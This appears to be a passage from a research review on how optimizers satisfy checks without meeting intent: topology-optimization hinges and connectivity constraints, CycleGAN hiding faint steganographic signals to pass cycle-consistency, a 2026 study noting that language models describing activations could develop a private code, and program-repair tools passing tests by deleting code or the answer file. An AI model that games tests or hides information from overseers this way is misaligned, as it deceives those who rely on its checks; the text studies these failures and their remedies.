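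Node-based densities are still used, for example in *Allen–Cahn Residual-Constrained Topology Optimization via an Augmented Lagrangian Method* (2026). Another option is to change the shape of the cells. *Multimaterial topology optimization using SIMP, DMO and gSF* (Kumar and Kumar, 2026) uses hexagons, which connect to their neighbours along edges, never only at a corner, and so reduce such mesh effects.

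### Hinges in mechanisms that should bend

A compliant mechanism transmits motion by bending and has no pins or joints. They are useful at microscopic scale, where reliable hinges are very hard to make. The designer applies a force at an input point and maximizes the motion at an output point. The designer wants a single flexible piece, but the optimizer tends to produce stiff bars that meet at one node.

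A node in these simulations has a position but no orientation, so two bars that share one node can push and pull on each other through it but rotate around it without resistance. Bending a real strip of material stores energy that would otherwise reach the output, so such a hinge scores better than any strip. *Topological synthesis of fluidic pressure-actuated robust compliant mechanisms* (2021) points out that real flexible joints always resist rotation to some extent. A manufacturer has to replace the single node with a thin flexible region, and the finished mechanism may perform worse than the simulated one.

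Hinges and checkerboards share the same local pattern of four cells around a node, with two solid cells on one diagonal and two empty cells on the other. Poulsen (2002), in *A simple scheme to prevent checkerboard patterns and one-node connected hinges*, addressed both with a single constraint that takes little computation and fits into existing programs. The constraint should ideally be zero, so the designer has no value to tune. It restricts the layout directly and does not change how the simulation treats shared nodes.

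Checkerboards form because the analysis overestimates their stiffness, whereas hinges form because they rotate without resistance, which the objective rewards. Rahmatalla and Swan (2005), in *Sparse monolithic compliant mechanisms using continuum structural topology optimization*, again placed densities at the nodes, which ruled out checkerboards, but many of their designs still had hinges. They describe two earlier attempts by other researchers to prevent hinges. Limiting the distortion energy in the hinge regions did not work, while limiting how far neighbouring material could rotate had some success.

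Their own remedy changes the conditions under which the optimizer judges a design. They attach stiff artificial springs to the input and output, optimize the layout, and then remove the springs. The idea comes from a simple calculation. If a force f acts on a spring of stiffness k in parallel with a mechanism of stiffness αk, the mechanism stores the energy

α f² / (2k(1 + α)²),

which is largest at α = 1. A mechanism 100 times softer than the spring receives only about 4% of that maximum. Rahmatalla and Swan therefore expected that a hinged, flexible design would transmit energy poorly against stiff springs, and that the optimizer would prefer continuous material.

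They tested this on a force inverter, whose output moves opposite to the push at its input. The design space was a 3 cm square divided into 100 by 100 elements, and the optimizer could fill 30% of them with aluminium. Each of the two springs had the stiffness of the completely solid square, a hundredth of it or a ten-thousandth of it, which gave nine combinations. Only the combination with both springs at full stiffness produced a design without hinges. A gripper showed the same trend.

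The hinge-free inverter was at first far too stiff to be useful, so Rahmatalla and Swan lowered the limit on how much material it could use. The output movements below follow from their results for a push of 100 newtons, with a spring at the output representing the object the mechanism moves.

| Inverter | Output movement against a soft object (10⁵ N/m) | Output movement against a stiff object (10⁷ N/m) |
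| --- | --- | --- |
| Hinged, 30% material | 122 µm | 6.6 µm |
| Hinge-free, 30% material | 0.17 µm | 0.17 µm |
| Hinge-free, 10% material | 2.7 µm | 2.1 µm |
| Hinge-free, 3% material | 79 µm | 8.8 µm |

With the same amount of material, removing the hinges reduced the movement against the soft object by a factor of about 700. But the hinged figures are unrealistic, since Rahmatalla and Swan expect that design to break almost immediately under load. With 3% material, the hinge-free inverter moved about two thirds as far as the hinged design against the soft object, and farther than it against the stiff one.

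Rahmatalla and Swan also transferred the two sparsest designs to a finer mesh of a different element type. A design that relied on faulty joints should perform worse there, but the ratio of output to input movement was at least as high as before. When the output moved 3 mm, the peak stresses were 31 and 71 megapascals, below the yield stress of many aluminium alloys. This simulation is good evidence that the sparse designs have no hidden hinges. The general claim that stiff springs prevent hinges has weaker support, since it rests on two kinds of mechanism and an energy argument that they call a postulate.

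### Connectivity as a temperature

Optimizing for stiffness rarely leaves loose pieces of material, because they carry no load. Other objectives can reward these floating islands, which improve some designs for blocking sound or vibration but can't be built. *A practical review on promoting connectivity in topology optimization* (Cool, Aage and Sigmund, 2025) surveys constraints that prevent such islands, or the opposite problem of enclosed cavities, which trap unused powder in 3D printing.

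The most common of these constraints is the virtual temperature method. To find solid islands, the program pretends that solid material generates heat and conducts it well, while empty space insulates. It holds chosen boundaries at zero temperature and solves

∇·(k∇T) + Q = 0, with T = 0 on the boundary Γ,

where T is the temperature, k the conductivity and Q the heat source. Heat from connected material flows out through the boundary, but heat in an island accumulates. The constraint is T_max ≤ T̄, where T_max is the highest temperature and T̄ a threshold that the designer sets. Exchanging the roles of solid and empty space detects enclosed cavities.

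Unlike a count of connected pieces, this checker is sensitive to width. Suppose an island of 100 cells, each generating one unit of heat, connects to the boundary through a link 5 cells long and w cells wide, and solid material has a conductivity of 1. Ignoring the heat generated in the link itself, the temperature difference across the link is 100 × 5 / w, which is 500 for a link one cell wide and 100 for a link five cells wide. If T̄ is a little above 100, the link must be about five cells wide, but if T̄ is above 500, one cell is enough. The optimizer could also pass by shrinking the island or shortening the link. Cool and colleagues describe the original method as highly dependent on the designer's settings. A later version reduces this dependence by making the heat source fade as the temperature approaches a fixed value.

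Another constraint on enclosed cavities uses flood fill, the algorithm behind the paint-bucket tool in drawing programs, to find empty cells with no path to the outside. It has a loophole much like the one-pixel link, because a passage one cell wide satisfies it. Cool and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a minimum width for empty regions. They also describe a method for handling weak grey links, which have intermediate density, in the design of tiny gyroscopes. The method replaces the grey material with empty space and compares the vibration frequencies before and after. A large change shows that the design depended on the grey links, so the constraint limits how far the frequencies may fall.

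A repeating pattern can also satisfy a connectivity constraint while remaining disconnected. A program usually optimizes one cell of the pattern and treats its edges as continuous with the next copy. The material within the cell can then form one body and satisfy a constraint on vibration frequencies, even though the repeated pattern consists of separate rows or pieces. For a flat pattern, checking a block of two by two cells detects this problem.

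Persistent homology, the method behind the topological losses for images, can also limit the number of holes in a structure. *Explicit topology control in isogeometric topology optimization using persistent homology* (2026) reports a standard test in which a limit of three holes took effect at iteration 30, when the design had seven. One iteration later, the design had three. This abrupt change disrupted the load path, and the compliance fell again only as the optimizer re-established that path. The number of holes was stable from iteration 45. Here the base objective measured what the quick repair had damaged, so further optimization improved the structure.

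### Five constraints on a sandwich panel

Cool and colleagues compared five constraints on a problem where disconnected designs have a large advantage. The optimizer had to arrange nylon-like plastic in the core between the two plates of a sandwich panel so that as little sound as possible passed through between 2,500 and 3,000 hertz. Without a connectivity constraint, it separated the plates completely. The resulting panel reduced the sound by 135.1 decibels, but it had practically no vertical stiffness and could not be made as one part. The connected designs reduced the sound by roughly 60 to 95 decibels.

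For each constraint, Cool and colleagues varied the tolerance, ran the optimizer from six random starting layouts and kept the best result. The table lists the sound reduction at the strictest and loosest of the four tolerances they examined closely, and shows the design at the strictest.

| Constraint | What it limits | Sound reduction, strictest to loosest | Strictest design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
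| Virtual temperature | Highest temperature, with the bottom plate kept cold | 71.6 to 92.4 dB | Many small features that carry heat |
| Mechanical eigenvalue | Lowest vibration frequency | 63.4 to 86.6 dB | Cross-shaped core |
| Static compliance | Deformation under a load on the top plate | 61.8 to 84.6 dB | Bulky, rigid block |
| Self-weight compliance | Deformation under the panel's own weight | 66.3 to 93.7 dB | Most material near the bottom, slender link to the top |
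| Spectral graph | Lowest eigenvalue of an abstract diffusion problem | 64.5 to 90.8 dB | Bulky base, slender links to the top |

The slender links are, in a sense, minimal edits. Under self-weight, extra material near the top adds to the load, so the optimizer connects the upper plate with as little material as it can. The links are still wider than a single point because every constraint applied to an eroded version of the design, in which all solid parts are thinner. A link that disappears under erosion does not count as a connection. Features in the upper part of the self-weight designs and in the virtual-temperature designs were close to the minimum allowed width. The designer's choice of minimum therefore determined the width of the connection, as the radius did in the width-aware loss for blood vessels.

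Loosening a tolerance improved the acoustics a lot at first and then much less. With the static compliance constraint, raising the permitted deformation from 4 to 10 times that of a solid core added 21 decibels, while raising it further to about 15 times added less than 2. The acoustics were more sensitive to the virtual temperature limit, and raising it from 1.75 to 2.25 times the solid core's temperature added nearly 14 decibels. Cool and colleagues say that adding the requirement to the objective with a weight, as in the general form B + λV, would give similar results.

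They also measured each design against the four constraints it had not been optimized for. The strictest virtual-temperature design deformed 123 times as much under load as a solid core. Loosening the temperature limit first reduced this figure to 65 and then raised it to 193, so a design that was better connected by the thermal measure could be weaker. Designs that met the eigenvalue constraint more strictly were also stiffer under both kinds of load, but the reverse did not hold. The spectral graph constraint agreed best with the others, although its link to any physical property is the least intuitive.

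The panel had to carry loads as well as hold together, so Cool and colleagues advise choosing a constraint whose physics is close to that purpose. Static compliance is one such constraint and takes little compute, but it guarantees only a path between the load and the support. An island of material elsewhere in the core would barely affect it, so removing islands also requires a penalty on total material.

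## Image translation: consistency achieved by a hidden signal

In image translation, the edit that satisfies the constraint can be invisible, unlike a narrow link in a mask or a corner joint in a beam, which can be seen on close inspection. Image translation turns one kind of image into another, such as an aerial photo into a street map, while keeping its content. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which learns to do this from a set of photos and a separate set of maps, with no record of which map belongs to which photo.

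CycleGAN trains four neural networks together. One generator, G, turns a photo x into a map G(x), and the other, F, turns a map y into a photo F(y). Two discriminators, one for photos and one for maps, learn to tell real images from generated ones. A generator's adversarial loss is low when the discriminator classifies its output as real, but this does not ensure that a map shows the place in the photo. Zhu and colleagues point out that a network could pair photos with maps at random and still produce realistic maps.

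They therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, which requires an image to return unchanged after a translation there and back, much as a sentence should survive translation from English to French and back:

L_cyc = E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁,

where E is the average over the training images and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixel values. The full objective is the adversarial losses plus λ times L_cyc, with λ = 10, so it has the form B + λV. The intent is that the translated image should keep the content of the original, but the loss measures only whether F can recover the original from it.

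### Details that vanish and return

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that one of these two properties can hold without the other. (Steganography is hiding a message inside an innocuous one.) They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photos and 1,000 maps, then gave it a new photo containing a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, but the photo reconstructed from that map had every dot in place. They saw similar behaviour with nearly every aerial photo, and with other datasets.

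To locate the information, they first amplified the local contrast in the generated maps. This revealed a fine texture in areas that had looked empty. A real map treated the same way did not show this texture.

They then added random noise to generated maps and measured how much the reconstructed photos changed, averaging over 50 photos. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction, but noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels had little effect. Most of the information about the photo was therefore in faint variations from one pixel to the next, not in the visible roads and buildings.

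In another test, Chu and colleagues pasted a tree onto a grass field in two different places and recorded how each tree changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstructed photo contained both trees. Adding one of the changes to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree, so the code depended on the surrounding image.

Chu and colleagues connect the signal to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, chosen changes that greatly alter a network's output. They used gradient descent to adjust an unrelated map until F turned it into a target photo. An imperceptible change was enough for virtually any starting map. The cycle loss has almost the same form as this attack, because it trains G to produce maps that make F output a particular photo. An ordinary attack leaves the target network fixed, but the cycle loss also trains F. The change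 needed to produce a convincing photo shrank during training, which indicates that F was becoming more responsive to faint signals.

### Why hiding is cheap

A map omits roof colours, trees and shadows, so many photos share the same correct map. Chu and colleagues attribute the hidden signal to this difference in information, and a short calculation shows why. Take two equally common photos, a and b, with the same correct map. If G outputs that map for both, F receives identical inputs and returns a single photo, f. By the triangle inequality,

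‖f − a‖₁ + ‖f − b‖₁ ≥ ‖a − b‖₁,

so the average error is at least half the distance d between the two photos. The honest translation costs at least λd/2, or 5d at λ = 10. A faint mark that distinguishes the two maps allows F to return the right photo each time, which brings this cost close to zero.

The mark adds little to the adversarial loss, because the discriminators score only how real an image looks, without comparing a map with its photo. The map also has plenty of room for the mark. A colour map of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, and shifting each by at most one level would store one bit per value. That is about 24 kilobytes in total, comparable to the size of a JPEG photo of the same dimensions.

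In the road example, the full repair passed the connectivity check but had a higher loss than the thin line. Here the honest translation fails the check, so a larger λ increases the advantage of hiding. At λ = 100, the honest translation has a loss of at least 50d.

However, lowering λ is not a reliable fix. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, translated video-game frames into segmentation maps, which give each kind of object its own colour. In one frame, CycleGAN gave a car the colours for building and tree but still reconstructed the car perfectly. When they reduced the weights on the two halves of the cycle loss from 10 to values such as 5 and 3, without any other defence, the translations became unreliable.

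They also found signs of a hidden signal in a task where neither domain had more information than the other. The model had to replace one computer-generated actor with another while keeping the background, lighting and viewpoint the same. Its reconstructions were about six times as sensitive to noise as those of a model trained to withstand noise. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a hidden code can be easier to learn than the intended translation, even when that translation could pass the consistency check.

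### Noise and denoisers between the generators

The most direct remedy is to disturb the generated image before the second generator receives it. Bashkirova and colleagues do this by adding noise, so the loss for photos becomes ‖F(G(x) + noise) − x‖₁. Noise about as strong as the hidden signal makes the signal useless for reconstruction, so producing it does little to reduce G's loss.

To estimate how much a model still hides, they replaced every pixel of a generated segmentation map with the nearest colour in the official palette, which erases faint variations but keeps the visible labels. A larger increase in reconstruction error after this step means the model relied more on a hidden signal. On the game frames, training with noise reduced this increase from 27.4 to 9.2. But noise provides no information about which labels are right, and the share of correct labels, averaged over classes,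 rose only from 22.6% to 24.0%. A model trained on matched pairs reached 40.4%. On aerial photos and maps, training with noise reduced the increase in error from 21.8 to 12.3 and raised accuracy from 23.3% to 24.2%.

Bashkirova and colleagues also tried an extra discriminator that receives the original photo and its reconstruction in random order and must identify the reconstruction. It reduced hiding about as much as noise did on the game frames (to 11.4) and more than noise did on the maps (to 7.5). A perfect reconstruction from a hidden signal would also pass this test, and the model still hid some details, such as road markings. The models with this discriminator also had much lower weights on the cycle loss, which may explain part of the reduction.

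In *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022) used a cycle to help train a network that labels street scenes. Unlike CycleGAN, this network also learned from correct labels. It gives each pixel 20 scores, one for each class, and the second generator reconstructs the photo from those scores. They compared random noise with quantization, which rounds each score to one of a few permitted values.

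| Training method | Mean overlap with true regions (%) | Reconstruction quality (dB, higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cycle | 40.2 | – |
| Cycle without noise | 39.4 | 25.37 |
| Cycle with the best level of random noise | 42.1 | 24.96 |
| Cycle with 2-bit quantization | 45.1 | 25.30 |
| Cycle with 1-bit quantization | 7.7 | 24.38 |

With 2-bit quantization, the network recognized traffic signs, trucks, buses and trains, which the version without a cycle missed completely. Across nine strengths of random noise, the overlap varied between 38.7% and 42.1% with no steady trend.

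Löhdefink and Fingscheidt infer from the better segmentation that quantization stopped the hidden signal. There is some reason to doubt this, because reconstruction quality barely changed. With two bits for each of 20 scores, the rounded scores could still hold 40 bits per pixel, more than the 24 bits of an ordinary colour photo, so they had room for a detailed code.

In *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, Porav, Musat and Newman (2019) placed a denoising network between the generators to remove faint, fine detail. In day-to-night translation, the method produced training images that gave better segmentation results than those from standard CycleGAN and two other translation systems.

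### Missing nuclei in synthetic training images

Hidden signals do practical harm when people use the translated images as data. Marking every cell nucleus in a microscope image takes expert labour, so researchers sometimes draw random ellipses as a mask, have CycleGAN turn the mask into a realistic microscope image, and train a segmentation network on the pair.

*Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) shows a severe failure of this method. The generated image contains one visible nucleus, but the second generator recovers the whole mask of many nuclei almost perfectly. The cycle loss is therefore low, even though most labels in the mask match nothing visible in the image. The discriminator does little to correct this, because a microscope image with fewer nuclei still looks real.

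Their remedy, which resembles JPEG compression, splits the generated image into coarse and fine patterns and removes the finest half before reconstruction. They compared it with random noise and with Porav and colleagues' denoiser. For each method, they generated synthetic data three times, trained a segmentation network on it and tested the network on real images. The table gives average scores on a varied dataset from the 2018 Data Science Bowl, a public competition. The first three columns count a nucleus as found if the predicted and true outlines overlap by at least 50%, and the last column requires 75%.

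| Treatment of the generated image | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | F1, stricter overlap (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.3 | 63.7 | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| Fine-pattern filter | 94.0 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 67.4 |
| Denoiser | 92.3 | 62.8 | 74.7 | 62.4 |
| Random noise | 87.0 | 39.8 | 50.3 | 44.5 |

Precision is the share of predicted nuclei that are real, and recall is the share of real nuclei that the network finds. The filter raised precision by almost 20 percentage points but did not improve recall. One would expect this if the faulty pairs had trained the network to mark nuclei where the image shows none. On a more uniform dataset, where Utz and colleagues observed less hiding, the filter raised F1 only from 92.1% to 94.1% at the looser threshold.

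The denoiser left some of the hidden signal, and some reconstructed masks still contained nuclei that were missing from the images. Noise seems to have removed the signal but made training unstable, with a standard deviation in F1 of 37 points between runs. Even with the filter, the generated images differed from the original masks. Utz and colleagues worked around this by using the reconstructed mask as the label, since it matched the image once the hidden signal was gone. This made the labels more accurate, but the translation still didn't preserve the content of the input.

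### StegoGAN: a separate channel for the missing information

Noise and filters leave the underlying conflict in place, because the loss still demands details that the translated image should not contain. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map a fourth colour channel to hold the extra information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *StegoGAN*, built a more elaborate version of this idea. Suppose that the maps contain place names, which have no counterpart in aerial photos. For the round trip from map to photo and back, StegoGAN works as follows:

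1. The first part of the map-to-photo generator converts the map into a grid of features.
2. A small additional network scores each feature from 0 to 1 according to how far it lacks a counterpart in photos.
3. The rest of the generator produces the photo from the features that have a counterpart.
4. The program adds faint noise to the photo to destroy any hidden signal, and gives the withheld features directly to the photo-to-map generator, which uses them to restore the place names.

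The separate channel also addresses the opposite error, in which a generator trained on maps with place names tends to add invented names to the maps it makes from photos. It does this because the discriminator tends to reject maps without names. During training, StegoGAN gives the photo-to-map generator the withheld features from a real map, so it can produce realistic names without inventing them. After training, the generator receives only the photo.

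Wu and colleagues tested StegoGAN on images without the feature in question, so any occurrence in the output was invented. In one test, they trained it on healthy brain scans of one type and scans of another type, 60% of which showed tumours. When it translated 335 healthy scans, a tumour detector wrongly marked 1.1 pixels in every 10,000, compared with 21.9 for CycleGAN and 15.1 for the best of four other methods. In a test with maps, StegoGAN invented no highways, even when 65% of the training maps contained them. These tests measure invented content, not how much hidden signal remains.

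The new channel creates another shortcut, since a model could send everything through it and translate nothing. A penalty on the number of withheld features discourages this. Without the penalty, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real maps rose from 77 to 271. Even with the penalty, the channel carried more than it needed to. On French maps, the withheld regions covered 81% of the lettering, but lettering made up only 26% of their area. A stronger penalty makes the images look better but allows more invented features, so the designer has to tune it. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that deciding which features lack a counterpart is subjective, since any two datasets differ when described in enough detail.

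### Reconstruction losses since 2025

The CycleGAN results are now mostly of historical interest, but designers still use its cycle loss. Many current image generators are diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise, often over many steps. The *Cycle Diffusion Model for Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025) alters brain images to match a different condition and uses a cycle loss to preserve the anatomy. *CycleDiff* (2025) translates images without matched pairs. It adds a second loss based on the features of a pretrained image network, because the cycle loss alone does not recover all the texture and structure. *Ouroboros* (2025) trains one model to estimate the properties of a scene from a photo and another to produce the photo from those properties. It combines the cycle loss with losses specific to each task. These leave less room for a hidden code wherever the correct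 intermediate result is known.

*Anchoring on Reality* (2026), a paper on transferring makeup between photos of faces, makes a familiar criticism of cycle losses in diffusion models, that they mainly check whether the source can be recovered and do not supervise the details of the translated image. Its alternative reconstructs the real photo that supplied the makeup, to test whether the result carries that makeup's details. This is still a reconstruction test, so a faint signal could in principle help satisfy it. The measurements of hidden signals described above come from GANs, the adversarially trained networks that include CycleGAN, and applying them to diffusion models is an extrapolation.

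The same question arises when the intermediate result is text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports training one language model to describe another model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent its internal state. A third model reconstructs the activations from the description, and the closer the reconstruction, the higher the describing model's reward. According to the paper, nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activations. The describing and reconstructing models could in principle develop a private code.

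To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on ordinary summaries and then added a KL-divergence penalty during reinforcement learning. The reconstruction explained 30–40% of the variance after the first stage and 60–80% after the second, and the descriptions became more informative.

One experiment tested whether the meaning of the words mattered. The model under study, Claude Opus 4.6, was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers replaced rabbits and carrots in the description with mice and cheese, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, so the reconstruction depends at least partly on what the words mean. But a description can support a good reconstruction and still contain false details, such as naming a king when the passage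 mentions only his dynasty.

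## Program repair: patches that delete the failing function

Automated repair tools change a faulty program until it passes its test suite, a set of inputs with checks on what the program does with them. The structural constraint is that every test passes, and the intent is that the program works. A patch that fixes the fault can pass the tests, whereas in image translation an output that met the intent often could not pass the check. But a patch that removes the code behind the failing test can also pass, and it is usually much easier to find.

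GenProg, the best-known early tool, follows a method called generate-and-validate:

1. A developer supplies the faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails.
2. GenProg ranks the program's statements by suspicion. Statements that run during the failing test rank high.
3. It makes variants of the program by deleting a suspicious statement, replacing it, or inserting another one next to it. New statements are always copies from elsewhere in the program.
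4. It scores each variant by the number of tests it passes and makes further variants from the best ones.
5. It stops when a variant passes every test.

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs for $8 each.

A patch is plausible if the patched program passes every test in the suite. It is correct if the program also behaves properly on inputs the suite leaves out. For example, a web shop might refuse an order when the quantity is greater than or equal to the stock, although it should refuse only orders that exceed the stock. A test that orders 1 item from a stock of 5 passes, but a test that orders all 5 fails. Deleting the stock check makes both tests pass, but the shop then sells goods it does not have.

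### Kali, a tool that can only delete

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches from GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE. They reran the tests, compared the outputs with the correct ones, and then analysed each plausible patch by hand.

| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Equivalent to a single deletion | Correct |
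| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

Inserting a statement that ends a function or the program early also counts as a single deletion here, because the code after it no longer runs. GenProg was reported to fix 55 of the 105 bugs, but its five correct patches, all deletions, fixed only 2. Part of the shortfall is due to the benchmark, since 36 of its 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the program did.

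Most of the patches were not even plausible, because the test scripts had accepted wrong outputs. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests ran on the patched version of PHP, and GenProg counted a crash of that script as a pass.

The plausible deletions often did damage that the tests didn't detect. Typically, the failing test was the only one that used a feature, so removing the feature made no other test fail. Patches for one libtiff bug removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code. Other patches left programs unable to handle standard tasks, such as decompressing ordinary files.

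Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to find out how much the more elaborate searches contributed. Kali forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts an early return, or deletes a statement. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3. AE had the same totals, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 bugs and correct ones for 2. Kali searched fewer than 1,700 candidates per bug, while the other tools' search spaces seem to have contained tens of thousands.

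### The same problem in Java

To check whether the result was peculiar to old C programs with poor tests, Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, ran three tools on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from well-tested Java projects. The tools were Java versions of GenProg and Kali, plus Nopol, which repairs a program by changing or adding conditions. They found plausible patches for 47 bugs, and the researchers compared each patch with the developers' fix.

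| Tool | Plausible patches | Correct | Incorrect | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| jGenProg | 27 | 5 | 18 | 4 |
| jKali | 22 | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Nopol | 35 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 84 | 11 | 61 | 12 |

The researchers didn't know the subject well enough to judge the undecided patches. GenProg's method had a clearer advantage over pure deletion here than in the C benchmark, although the numbers are small.

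Nopol's results show that patches can also overfit, fitting the particular tests instead of the behaviour the tests are meant to represent. Suppose the web shop adds a third test, in which an order for 6 items from a stock of 5 must fail. Deleting the stock check no longer works. But a patch could refuse orders when the quantity is greater than or equal to the stock and the quantity is not 5. This patch passes all three tests but lets the shop sell 5 items from a stock of 3. Martinez and colleagues describe a similar patch that works only for 2 × 2 matrices because the failing test uses one.

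### Why the search finds deletions first

In the road example, the thin line beat the full repair because it had a lower penalty. GenProg's score has no such penalty and counts only passed tests, so a deletion and a correct repair both get the same top score. Deletion wins because the search is more likely to reach it first.

The score also gives the search little guidance. For most bugs in the C benchmark, the original program failed only one test. A variant that still fails that test scores no better than the original, however close it is to a correct repair. Qi and colleagues conclude that the search can easily become random. RSRepair, which searches at random, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg.

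A random search is most likely to find whichever kind of passing patch is most common. Deletion takes one edit at the right location, but a correct patch often requires code that the program does not contain. In the web shop, GenProg could insert the correct check only if the same line already existed elsewhere in the program. Qi and colleagues cite a study of more than 7,000 changes by human programmers, in which only 3–17% could have been assembled from existing lines.

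Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, measured how rare correct patches are in the search spaces of two later tools, SPR and Prophet, which can also write new conditions. They tried 16 search spaces on the 69 genuine bugs in the C benchmark. For 45 of the bugs, no space contained a correct patch, and for another 15, no space contained more than one. Plausible patches were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones, but only tens of times as common for PHP, which had at least ten times as many tests as any other program in the benchmark.

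These ratios largely determine what an unguided search returns. If one correct patch and 300 incorrect ones pass the tests, a tool that tries candidates in random order has a 1 in 301 (0.3%) chance of finding the correct one first. With 20 incorrect patches, the chance is 1 in 21, or about 5%. Enlarging the search space does not necessarily help. Long and Rinard found that larger spaces contained correct patches for more bugs, but the tools often repaired fewer, because testing took longer and the tools found more incorrect patches before reaching a correct one.

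### The sorting program that returned nothing

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a degenerate patch that GenProg produced when MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

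The story goes back at least to a conference keynote by Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators. In the slides, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer names the same laboratory and test, and adds that more tests produced a better repair. Weimer also co-authored the 2018 collection, so the two accounts are not independent. Both are brief and give neither the program nor the tests.

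The test checks only that the output satisfies y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ, which is trivially true of an empty output. Sorting also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input. People who write formal specifications for proof checkers can forget this condition too.

Weimer's slides also describe a web server with five tests and a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which send data to the server. GenProg removed POST handling altogether. Adding a sixth test led to a high-quality repair. In another project, the tests compared the program's output with a file of trusted answers. One patch passed by deleting that file and outputting nothing. This patch tampered with the checker, unlike the empty list, which satisfied an intact one. Weimer suggests checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass any given test.

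### When a deletion is right or informative

Some bugs consist of code that should not be there. One of Kali's correct patches disabled an if statement in a PHP function for comparing strings. The developers had fixed the bug by removing the same statement.

Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020) looked for such cases on a larger scale in *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*. They ran jKali on 1,918 failed builds of Java projects, each with exactly one failing or crashing test. (A build compiles and tests a program.) jKali found plausible patches for 52 builds, or 2.7%, compared with 26% of the bugs in the C benchmark. They infer that earlier studies overestimated how often deletion works because of how those studies selected bugs. They then established why each of the 52 deletions had passed.

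| Reason the deletion passed | Builds |
| --- | --- |
| It was correct | 2 |
| The tests checked too little | 24 |
| The test itself was wrong | 9 |
| The program no longer reached the failing check in the test | 6 |
| The test failed only intermittently, so the deletion was irrelevant | 11 |

Deletion was the right repair in only two of the 52 builds, but in the other 50 it exposed a problem with the tests. In one build, a programmer had made the program trim its output without updating the test, and jKali's patch undid the change. The developers fixed the tests or test data in 19 of the 52 builds.

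The studies disagree on whether a deletion shows where the bug is. Of Kali's 24 plausible but incorrect patches for C programs, 13 changed the same line as the developers' fix. Ginelli and colleagues found any overlap between the deletion and the developers' fix in only 4 of the 14 builds where the developers had changed the program itself. They recommend using deletions as hints about the cause of a failure rather than as a guide to the exact line.

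GenProg's creators, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, defend the tool in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025). They write that many of its design decisions mattered less than its demonstration that useful automatic patches were possible.

### Stronger tests, new tests and learned rankings

Adding tests reliably eliminates bad patches but does not always lead to good ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed GenProg's incorrect patches, and repeated the runs that had produced those patches. GenProg found 13 new patches for two bugs, all incorrect. After the researchers added tests against these as well, it found none. The main reason is probably that GenProg's search space contains few correct patches. SPR's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's.

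Better tests can help more when the tool is able to generate a correct repair. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?*, a 2019 study of correct patches, summarizes an experiment with GenProg and RSRepair on 998 bugs in which test suites that covered more of the program led to better patches.

Testers can also hold tests back and use them only to judge the finished patch. Qi and colleagues found or wrote a test that exposed each incorrect patch they analysed. But they wrote many of these tests after studying the patches, so ordinary held-out tests would miss some of the faults.

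A third approach uses information from outside the test suite. Prophet learns the features of successful human patches from past projects and first tries the candidates that most resemble them. Its standard search space contained a correct patch for 19 of the 69 bugs. Prophet's first plausible patch was correct for 15 of those 19, compared with 11 for SPR, which uses hand-written ranking rules. Prophet's result is far better than that of the random search in the calculation above. But because Prophet ranks patches rather than rejecting them, it can still return an incorrect patch when its search space contains no correct one.

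### Coding agents and impossible tests

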